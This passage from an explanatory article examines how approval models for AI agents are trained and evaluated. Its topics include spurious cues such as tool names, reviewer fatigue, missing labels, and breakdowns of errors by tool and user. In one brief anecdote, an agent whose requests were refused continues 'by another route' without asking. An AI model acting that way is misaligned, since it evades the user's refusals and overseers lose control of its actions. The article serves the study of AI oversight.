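More data helped some robots much more than others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 0.057 to 0.437 and then to 0.603. The reaching robot's rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, and the scratching robot almost never succeeded. In another task, with a simulated running robot, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true reward at the two larger dataset sizes. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depended almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

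The researchers also varied what the network could see and how reliable the feedback was:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The true reward for reaching depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. Removing the other inputs, such as joint angles and rotation speeds, greatly improved the robot's performance, and leaving more of them in made it steadily worse. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was relevant to the task.
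- **Label noise.** The researchers simulated people who chose somewhat randomly, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of poor attempts, or picked the wrong option 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance dropped sharply. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
- **Hidden causes.** In one version of the feeding task, the network could not see what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 0.040, compared with 0.973 when the network had all the relevant inputs. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward and not for doing the task.

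The network failed to combine its inputs correctly even when they contained all the information it needed to recognize scratching. Adding a single input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved performance. The office equivalent would be a field that records whether the user can recover a file, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from a folder path and a backup schedule. The robots' success rates don't predict an approval model's error rate, since the tasks and the training are so different. In both cases, though, accuracy on held-out examples from the same source cannot rule out a wrong standard.

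### Later evidence

In a later study, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a robot that handled the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model given numerical descriptions of the scene identified the better attempt 98% of the time, but only 54% of the time after the researchers swapped the colours. When the input was images, from which colour is especially easy to extract, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%.

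The damage varied greatly between tasks. With numerical input, the same method fell only from 100% to 98.7% on a pushing task, so even a perfect correlation does not guarantee that a model will follow the wrong feature. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task helped the ordinary methods only slightly. Hwang and colleagues got better results by also giving the model the reason for each choice.

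In real records the correlation is usually strong but not perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied its strength using language-model responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They gave truthfulness one quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, treated the response with the higher total as better, and trained Bradley–Terry models on these choices. They tested the models on new examples with the same correlation and on examples where the correlation was negative.

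| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy drops by only 1.7 percentage points from top to bottom on the ordinary test, which barely reveals the problem, but by 6.7 on the shifted examples. Both features affected the true reward here, so the models misjudged how much a relevant feature mattered rather than following a spurious one. An approval model could make the same mistake with, for example, the number of files and the sensitivity of their contents.

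Pooling several users' records can add another correlation, between what people want and what they ask for. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of people, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group wrote only its own type of prompt, all the models scored just under 55% on the combinations of group and prompt type missing from training. Similarly, if only programmers use the shell, a pooled approval model has no evidence about what a lawyer would approve there.

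The effect does not always appear in language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared three fine-tuning methods on synthetic tasks from 2025 with spurious correlations of 10% and 90%, and found that performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* why more data may not help even when the correlation is imperfect. They study a simplified case of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this case, the method amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses. A spurious feature gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that people do care about. Both are properties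 of the data source, so more comparisons from the same source do not remove the model's reliance on the feature, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) note in a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*.

The theorem holds "generically", which allows exceptions, and the office can be one. Moya and colleagues approximate the final weights, for small scores, by a set of linear equations. For the 200 records, with each feature coded as +1 or −1 and no constant, the equations for the weight on stakes (w₁) and the weight on the tool name (w₂) are

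w₁ + 0.96w₂ = 2
0.96w₁ + w₂ = 1.92.

The figure 0.96 is the share of records in which stakes and tool agree (98%) minus the share in which they disagree (2%). The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the tool name gets no weight if the model receives the stakes exactly. If it can judge them correctly only 90% of the time, the equations become

w₁ + 0.768w₂ = 1.6
0.768w₁ + w₂ = 1.92,

and the weights are about 0.31 on the stakes and 1.69 on the tool name. The figures are rough because the approximation is, but they agree with the earlier count. An approval model that has to guess the stakes will rely mainly on the tool name, however many such records the employee supplies.

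## Setting the standard and checking the approval records

Before testing an approval model, a developer can learn a lot from the records used to train it by writing down which features should change a decision, checking whether the user's answers follow that list, and looking for kinds of request that the records lack.

### Which features should count

A first list for the office assistant might look like this.

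| Feature of the request | Should it change the decision? | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the file | Yes | None |
| Whether a backup exists | Yes | None |
| Who outside the office sees the result | Yes | None |
| Whether the action fits the task | Yes | None |
| Tool name | No | The employee distrusts one tool |
| Time of day | No | A release freeze is in force |
| Number of earlier requests in the session | No | None |

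A release freeze is a period when a team forbids changes to software it is about to publish. The hour of a file edit usually doesn't matter, but if a freeze begins at 5 p.m., an edit at 6 p.m. could spoil the release. The developer should record "freeze in force" as a separate field, because a model that learns to reject evening edits will keep rejecting them after the freeze ends.

An employee may also have a good reason to distrust one tool, perhaps because it once corrupted a folder. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about permissions and found that 57% were more likely to approve a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 67% were less likely to approve one that did not fit the task.

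The developer cannot derive such a list from the approval records. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that when data from different circumstances are merged, another process with different spurious features could always have produced the same data. To adapt their numerical example to the office, suppose an employee gives 800 answers over two months. The stakes and the tool name both match the answer in 510 of them, only the stakes match in 90, only the tool name matches in 170, and neither matches in 30. Two different histories produce exactly these counts.

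| | First month | Second month | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee judges by stakes** | | | |
| Stakes match the answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Tool name matches the answer | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Employee judges by tool name** | | | |
| Stakes match the answer | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Tool name matches the answer | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The last column is the same in both histories. A developer who looks at each month separately can identify the employee's real reason, because it is the feature whose match rate stays constant.

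Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one set the correct label depended on the digit's shape, and in the other on its colour. A method that had to infer which images came from which circumstances scored 67% on the first set and 18% on the second, because it favoured shape both times. A method given this information scored 66% on the first set and 85% on the second.

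Approval records should therefore keep their dates, but dates may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that the circumstances must differ enough to expose every spurious feature. If the assistant uses the shell for contracts and the file tool for drafts in both months, both match rates stay constant. Bad habits can also be constant, so someone still has to decide whether a stable pattern is a reason for approval.

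Researchers also have to judge which correlations are spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the research literature and found that very few papers relied on a formal causal definition. In most, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. These tests can give conflicting results. If an employee refuses every shell command on principle, the tool name is irrelevant to the damage a command could do, but it is the employee's real reason for refusing, so it belongs on the list.

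### Who should settle the list

**The user** is the obvious person to ask, since the model acts in the user's place and people can often state their reasons. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager who set Anthropic's permission checker not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer who checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. Both based their choices on the stakes. The article promotes Anthropic's product, so it shows only that some users think this way.

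General questions work less well. Yan asked 35 people to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They had already answered two example questions about each kind of action, and their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases. Someone might let an assistant delete an obvious duplicate but not an old record, so "deletion" is too broad a category. When the assistant later asked about unrequested actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24 out of 56. Yan notes that some of these people may have reconsidered for good reasons. A developer would do better to ask about a concrete request, for example whether the employee's answer would change if the same deletion came through the other tool.

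**A written policy** is more consistent, and it can cover things an employee may not know about, such as a release freeze. Anthropic used one when grading real sessions for harm. Its scale runs from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. Separate scales are useful because an employee can knowingly request something dangerous.

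But somebody has to apply the policy to each request. Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions, then simulated rules that forbade one kind of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that a rule covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan also ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

**Several raters** can reveal which entries on the list are matters of fact. Yan's three annotators agreed closely about what tools can do, but agreement about risk may be weaker. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three reviewers rate 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is

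κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so the reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while a "cautious" one called only 45 safe. These reviewers were language models playing roles, and Turan gave them different attitudes to risk, so the result says little about how far real colleagues would disagree. It does illustrate that raters can read the same command and differ over how much risk to accept.

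The three methods suit different parts of the job. Raters can establish whether a folder has a backup and who owns it, and a policy can set limits that apply to everyone. Only the employee can say how much risk to accept with their own files, or whether a tool is untrustworthy. The raters should not see the employee's answers or, where possible, the tool name. Otherwise, their ratings may reproduce the pattern that the developer wants to test.

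### Whether the answers follow the stakes

A model can learn the right standard only from answers that reflect it. Anthropic tested this in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they answered an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

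Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's permission checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that did so well. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command and may have been less careful than an employee with real files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so 13.6% is an average over many people, and individual employees might catch anywhere from none to nearly all such commands.

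Anthropic's data on real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. The company graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the checker. Users could choose between the two modes, so differences in the work done in each mode may explain part of the gap.

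Reviewers did far better in Yan's experiment. People who had to approve each of an assistant's 18 actions blocked about 60% of the seven that went beyond their instructions. The prompts described each action in plain language, and unrequested actions were common enough to keep people alert. Of these 34 participants, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but 12 allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet and seven allowed a public post about their travels. The experiment simulated the whole day, and many of the actions were less dangerous than Anthropic's commands, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

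Poorly worded prompts may account for some bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A user's answer to such a prompt is weak evidence of what they would accept.

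Rejections can be ambiguous too. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. "Reject" might mean "not with this command" or "do not do this at all", and most approval records do not distinguish the two.

### What a 97% approval rate hides

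Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They are clearly willing to refuse, although they may reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than because it is dangerous.

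A model that approves everything scores 97% on records like these, but that score can be misleading. Suppose the employee in the earlier 200 office records had approved all the low-stakes requests but caught dangerous ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did. The records would then contain about 6 or 7 rejections among the 48 high-stakes requests, and the overall approval rate would again be about 97%.

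| Model | Agreement with careless answers | High-stakes requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97% | 48 of 48 |
| Follows the stakes exactly | 79% | 0 of 48 |

The correct model appears to be much worse.

Developers can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. For the office assistant, these could be prompts to delete a contract, with nothing deleted even if the employee approves. The employee should agree to such tests beforehand. With 20 planted prompts spread over several weeks, a reviewer like the average tester would catch about three. If the employee catches 18, their true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out answers as poor as the testers'.

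The developer can also show the employee a sample of old requests again, without time pressure and with the owner and backup status stated in plain words. If many answers change, the original records are a poor guide to the employee's considered judgment. If few change, an approval that surprised the developer may reflect a real preference.

### How fatigue creates a time cue

Fatigue is worse than random carelessness, which would make the records noisier, because it links the answer to a feature unrelated to the stakes. If the employee rejects fewer dangerous requests later in a session, the number of earlier requests predicts approval. The time of day may too, if sessions usually start in the morning.

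Several findings suggest that this happens. About a third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The fall from 17% to 5% that Anthropic measured is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

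Suppose the employee's rejection rate for contract deletions falls in the same way, and half of these requests come early in the session and half late. A model that takes each request's position in the session as an input predicts an 83% chance of approval early on and 95% later. A model without that input predicts 89% throughout. If the assistant acts without asking whenever the predicted chance is above 90%, it will delete contracts without asking late in the session under the first model, but will ask every time under the second.

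*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why adding an informative feature can do harm when a model learns from a proxy for the outcome that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Police make more arrests in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, so adding neighbourhood as a feature improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime. Under certain conditions, a developer should leave a feature out if, among otherwise similar cases, it is unrelated to the true outcome or is correlated with the true outcome and the proxy in opposite directions.

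The proxy is the employee's click, and the truth is what the employee would decide with full attention. With full attention, the employee would always reject a contract deletion. The table scores each model by the average squared difference between its predicted probability of approval and the answer, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. A lower score is better.

| Model's inputs | Error against the clicks | Error against the truth |
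|---|---|---|
| Stakes only | 0.098 | 0.792 |
| Stakes and position in session | 0.094 | 0.796 |

Adding the position improves predictions of the clicks by exactly as much as it worsens predictions of the truth. But both models perform terribly on contract deletions, and leaving out the position does not correct the answers themselves. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also stress that the true outcome is usually missing from the data, so deciding to exclude a feature depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against it. An employee's considered answers to old requests would supply some of the missing evidence.

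The developer should look for the effect by comparing early and late requests with the same stakes. A simple plot of approvals over the session could mislead, because the assistant may end the day with routine tidying that the user is right to approve.

If an agent asks about every action to collect more records, it could make the reviewer's fatigue worse. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the best rate of asking for a real employee is unknown.

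### Counting conflict cases and training on the cue alone

Once the stakes are rated, the developer can tabulate the ratings against each surface cue and count the conflict cases. The same method works on the comparison data that developers use to train language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that certain stylistic features appear at different rates in the responses people chose and the ones they rejected, and that models trained on such data disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

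In the 200 office records with correct answers, the employee approved 150 of the 152 file-tool requests (99%) and 2 of the 48 shell requests (4%). But the tool name made no difference once the stakes were equal, because the employee approved every low-stakes request and rejected every high-stakes one, whichever tool was used. This conclusion depends on only four conflict cases, two low-stakes shell requests and two high-stakes file-tool requests. If the employee would really approve only half of all shell requests to change drafts, there would still be a one in four chance that both of the recorded ones were approved.

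When there are dozens of possible cues, the developer can train a model on only one or a few of them, without the rest of the request, and see how well it does. This is called a partial-input baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used it on ten language datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The task was to say whether the second of two sentences followed from the first. Their model saw only the second sentence, which should have made the task close to guesswork. On the best-known dataset it scored 69%, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer, and it beat that simple strategy on six of the ten datasets.

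*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found the same problem at about the same time and traced it to how people had written the examples. For instance, a worker asked to contradict a given sentence might simply add "not". Approval records are produced differently, but the assistant's habits, such as always using the shell for contracts, can leave similar traces in them.

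Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure, which applies to the office as follows:

1. Choose the cue, such as the tool name.
2. Remove everything else from both the training and the test records.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training records.
4. Test it on the reduced test records.

The developer should then compare its score with that of a model that always gives the more common answer. In the office records, predicting from the tool name alone is 98% accurate, while always approving is 76% accurate. When 97% of answers are approvals, always approving is 97% accurate, so no model can beat it by more than 3 percentage points. A better measure is the average of two shares: the share of approvals the model predicts correctly and the share of rejections it predicts correctly. On this measure, always approving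 scores 50% whatever the approval rate, and the tool-name rule scores 97%.

A high score shows that the records permit a shortcut, but only tests on the full approval model can show whether it takes that shortcut. The title of *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same distinction for language models.

A low score doesn't prove safety either, because a shortcut may depend on a combination of cues. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which two code words, one in each sentence, together revealed the answer. Neither sentence alone helped, but a model that saw both could score perfectly. Real data can contain such patterns too. Their model's accuracy rose from 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence to 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the first. In the office, the employee might approve the file tool in the morning and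 the shell in the afternoon, and reject the reverse. Neither the tool nor the time would predict approval on its own, so the developer should also train on pairs of cues.

### Actions that never reached the user

All these checks use requests that the employee answered, so they leave out actions that a saved allow-rule let through. Unanswered actions are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. In the study of agents and files, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval.

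Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person, so a program trained on past cases has no outcomes for the people the judge detained. D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a small-loans company in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The company had repayment data only for loans its officers had approved.

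D'Amour explains how to calculate a range by assuming the best and the worst about the missing cases. Suppose the office assistant took 500 actions, of which the employee answered 200 and a saved rule for the file tool let 300 through. The tool-name rule makes 4 errors on the 200 and approves all of the 300. Its error rate is therefore between 0.8% (4 in 500), if the employee would have approved all 300, and 60.8% (304 in 500), if the employee would have rejected them all, and the records alone cannot narrow this range.

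Statisticians often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to the answered cases that resemble the unanswered ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) criticizes this method for assuming that every case had a real chance of getting a label. A saved rule removes that chance for every case it covers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by making the same assumption and also assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing does not depend on what the answer would have been. The employee could easily violate the second assumption by clicking "don't ask again" only for folders they know are unimportant, if the records do not show which folders those are.

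The developer can still ask the employee about an old action, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. The developer could ask about a random sample of 60 of the 300 actions, so each answer would represent five actions. If the employee considered all 60 carefully and approved them all, the developer could be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 300, or 15 actions, were unacceptable. The tool-name rule would then make at most about 19 errors in 500, or 4%.

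Sampling misses actions that the assistant never attempted. In the first month it never used the file tool on a contract, so the developer has to write the requests about that action.

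## Breaking down a model's errors by user, tool and type of data

After checking the approval records, a developer can test the model on answers held out of training and group its errors by user, tool and type of data. An overall accuracy of 85% could mean 85% on every kind of request, or near-perfect accuracy on calendar entries and accuracy no better than chance on bank details.

The most detailed published breakdown for AI agents comes from Wu and colleagues, whose predictor determines whether an agent may share a user's data. Like the office assistant's approval model, it learns from the user's own past answers. But those answers came from a survey in which no data was actually shared, and the requests were to share information, not to change or delete files.

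### The survey

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two for invalid responses. Each participant used a website to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 permission questions from a pool of 65. The pool covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Participants could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

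People often failed to notice that data was unnecessary. When they thought it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, so some of their answers are poor feedback. Wu and colleagues do not break down the model's errors by whether the data was necessary, although that would come closest to a breakdown by what the user should have approved.

The test of the predictor included only "always share" and "never share" answers, which together made up about 45% of the answers about necessary data. It therefore left out every case in which the participant wanted the agent to ask again.

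### The predictor and its overall score

One of the predictor's two parts is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It receives the user's age range, education, sex, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, along with their past decisions. The record of each decision includes the user's query, the type of data and the name of the tool that requested it.

The other part uses collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It learns a list of numbers for each user and each request, and combines the two lists into a score for how likely that user is to approve. Users who answer similarly end up with similar lists. The program adds these recommendations to the language model's prompt only for the 35% of requests where its confidence in them is high. Adding all of them made the predictions worse.

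The test set contained 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, of which 5,244 were grants and 2,319 were refusals. Wu and colleagues divided the questions into five parts and predicted the answers to each part from the other four. In the table, misses are refusals predicted as grants, and false blocks are grants predicted as refusals.

| Method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
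| Always grant | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Model without past answers | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Model with answers to 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Model with answers to 4–16 queries | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The 69.3% in the first row is calculated from the published counts (5,244 of 7,563). The full model is about 16 percentage points more accurate, but it still makes roughly 350 wrongful grants and 780 wrongful refusals.

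Without the user's past answers, the model is less accurate than a rule that grants everything. It can still tell some grants from refusals, since its accuracy on grants and its accuracy on refusals average 67.6%, compared with 50% for the rule. But most of the useful information comes from the user's own answers.

Later work supports this. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) used the same survey to predict the answers of 51 new people from their background traits alone. Its method ranked a granted request above one that was not granted about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It counted both "ask me" answers as not granted, which also made the task harder. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to condense each person's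 past answers into a short written profile. On other surveys, predictions from these profiles were up to 87% accurate, and 6 to 17 percentage points better than the same approach without personal information.

### Errors by tool and domain

The predictor was 92.0% accurate on requests from the calendar tool, but only 76.4% accurate on those from the cloud drive and from SMS, the text-messaging tool. People almost always let the calendar have their data, so a model can score well there just by predicting approval every time. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the calendar is safe to automate.

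A developer should therefore compare the model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy of always granting permission in that group. For the banking tool, 24.8% of survey answers were "always share" and 13.2% were "never share", so always granting would be right on roughly 65% of the definite answers (24.8 / (24.8 + 13.2)).

| Tool | Model's accuracy | Always granting (estimate) | Difference in points |
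|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 92.0% | 86–93% | −1 to +6 |
| Movie database | 89.0% | 97% | −8 |
| Tinder (dating app) | 88.8% | 81% | +8 |
| Banking | 80.3% | 65% | +15 |
| Lighting control | 80.0% | 85% | −5 |
| SMS | 76.4% | 71% | +5 |

The calendar's estimate is a range because the calendar appears in three domains with different answers. The estimates are probably a little high, because they come from questions about necessary data, where 76% of definite answers were grants, compared with 69% in the test set. Even so, the order changes a great deal. The model is most useful on banking, even though its accuracy there looks poor, and it may do worse on the movie database than always answering yes.

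The two kinds of error, which accuracy doesn't separate, are also most frequent in different domains. In the social domain, the model wrongly granted 23.3% of the requests that users had refused, the highest miss rate of any domain. In finance, it wrongly refused 28.3% of the requests that users had granted, the highest false-block rate.

### Small groups

Among the types of data, the model did worst on payment details, where it was 59.1% accurate and wrongly refused 87.5% of the sharing that users had permitted. Users permitted sharing in at most 47% of these cases, because otherwise the wrongful refusals alone would have pushed accuracy below 59.1%. Always refusing would therefore have been at least 53% accurate, and possibly more accurate than the model.

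Wu and colleagues do not give the number of decisions for each type of data, but it was probably small. Each question went to about 62 people (203 × 20 / 65), and fewer than half of the answers were definite. The figures for payment details are consistent with 13 correct predictions out of 22, with the model wrongly refusing 7 of 8 grants. If those were the counts, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 36% to 79%, and its false-block rate from 47% to nearly 100%.

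Checking many small groups will also produce some low scores by luck. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 85% on each of the survey's 75 broad types of data, with 22 decisions for each. There would still be about a 20% chance that at least one type scored 59% or lower.

Similar results in related groups are harder to dismiss. The model wrongly refused 72.2% of permitted requests for personal identification numbers and 66.7% of those for driver's licence numbers, so it seems to refuse too often when information sounds sensitive. It was 100% accurate on fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone was willing to share.

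Statisticians partly correct for small groups by pulling each group's score towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has fewer cases. A simple way to do this is to add imaginary cases that score at the average rate. Adding 20 such cases to the 22 for payment details gives (13 + 0.851 × 20) / 42, or about 71%. The number 20 is only an example; in practice it would depend on how much the groups really differ. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compared several such methods with scoring each group separately, and found that they gave substantially more accurate estimates. That work concerned groups of people, but small groups of requests pose the same statistical problem. The adjusted score can also hide a real weakness, so a developer who sees 13 out of 22 should collect more answers about payments before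 relying on either figure.

### Errors by user

The model's overall accuracy was 85.1%, but its accuracy varied widely between users. It was more than 90% accurate for 35.4% of users and made no errors for 12.7%. Its average accuracy was 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst and 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best. Sorting users by their scores exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the bottom fifth includes people for whom the model did badly by chance.

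The best-predicted users had given the model more past answers than the other group, covering an average of 11.7 queries compared with 9.4. They had also answered more consistently across domains. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, trust in AI or the other traits they reported.

One user generally shared data in the smart-home, travel and health domains but refused in the social, finance and shopping domains. The model was 49.0% accurate for this person, about the same as tossing a coin. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model applied the user's habits in one group of domains to the other. For instance, when the prompt contained mostly answers about travel and health, the model would predict approval for financial requests too.

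The published figures suggest that this user was quite predictable. The share of requests they approved had a standard deviation of 0.43 across domains. The highest possible value is about 0.5, for someone who approves everything in half of the domains and nothing in the rest. Predicting the user's usual answer in each domain would have matched at least four-fifths of their decisions, by a rough calculation that counts every domain equally. The model did not make good use of this pattern. An approval model for the office could fail in the same way if hundreds of approvals for changing drafts made it expect approval for changing contracts.

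Other people's answers were a second source of errors. The recommendations from similar users were 99.5% correct for the best-predicted group and 89.5% correct for the worst-predicted group. The language model nearly always followed the correct recommendations, but it tended to follow the incorrect ones too. An approval model trained only on one employee's records would avoid this error, but it would have less data to use when the employee had given few answers.

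*PrivacySIM* breaks down errors by user in a different way. It tested nine newer language models on five surveys, including this one, giving them people's traits but none of their past answers. The best model predicted 40.4% of answers correctly, and questions usually had four or five options. Four of the models did worst on people who used AI heavily, especially those who expressed little concern about privacy. The proposed explanation is that the models overestimated how much experienced users would share. If so, experience with AI is a spurious feature, and a single average over all users would have hidden it.

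### Earlier predictors for phones

Researchers encountered these differences between users a decade ago, when phones began asking permission for apps to read a user's location or messages. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) proposed a classifier that would interrupt users only when a request would probably go against their expectations. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues then built the phone classifier mentioned earlier, which had 96.8% accuracy (*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, 2017). While 131 people used their own phones, the researchers asked them whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made.

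Wijesekera and colleagues warned that averages could mislead, and divided their users into two types. "Defaulters", 53% of users, refused either at most about 10% of requests or at least about 90%. "Contextuals" varied their answers with circumstances such as whether the app was visible on the screen.

| Method | Defaulters | Contextuals |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the user's first answer for each app and permission | 93.3% | 64.5% |
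| Classifier trained only on other people's answers | 86.4% | 56.2% |
| Classifier that also uses the person's own answers | 99.2% | 75.5% |

These are median accuracies from a version that predates the 96.8% figure. Even the crudest method works for Defaulters, so a developer who tests an approval model mostly on them will learn little about how well it predicts the answers of someone who weighs each request. To the researchers' surprise, the name of the app requesting access did not help predict the answers. That result may not hold for AI agents, whose tools differ far more in what they can do.

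### Errors by confidence

Developers can also group predictions by the model's confidence score. Wu and colleagues had the language model output a score with each answer. When they kept only the predictions with the highest scores, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. On the 7,563 test decisions, an assistant that acted only on these predictions would act on about 1,960, get about 110 of those wrong, and have to ask the user about the remaining 5,600 or so.

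The language model's judgement may contribute little to this result. Without the language model, recommendations from similar users were 95.8% accurate on 27.3% of requests. It is also unclear which requests make up the confident quarter. If most were like the entertainment questions, where about 95% of definite answers were grants, always granting would have done about as well.

High confidence does not rule out a shortcut either. The earlier logistic regression that puts all its weight on the tool name predicts an 88% chance of approval both for a harmless change to a draft and for deleting a contract, because both use the file tool. The remedy of asking the user whenever the model is unsure would not catch that deletion.

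*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test for when to ask the user. Its system, ARIEL, looks for a past decision that implies the answer to the new request. If a user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If no past decision implies an answer, it asks the user. A developer can trace each automatic answer to the past decision behind it, which is much harder when a language model decides by reading a list of examples.

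### Whether the tool name causes the errors

A breakdown by tool shows which tools have the most errors, but it cannot show that the tool's name caused them. In the travel questions, the agent always used the cloud drive to fetch documents such as passport scans and visa records, so the tool, the type of data and the stakes changed together.

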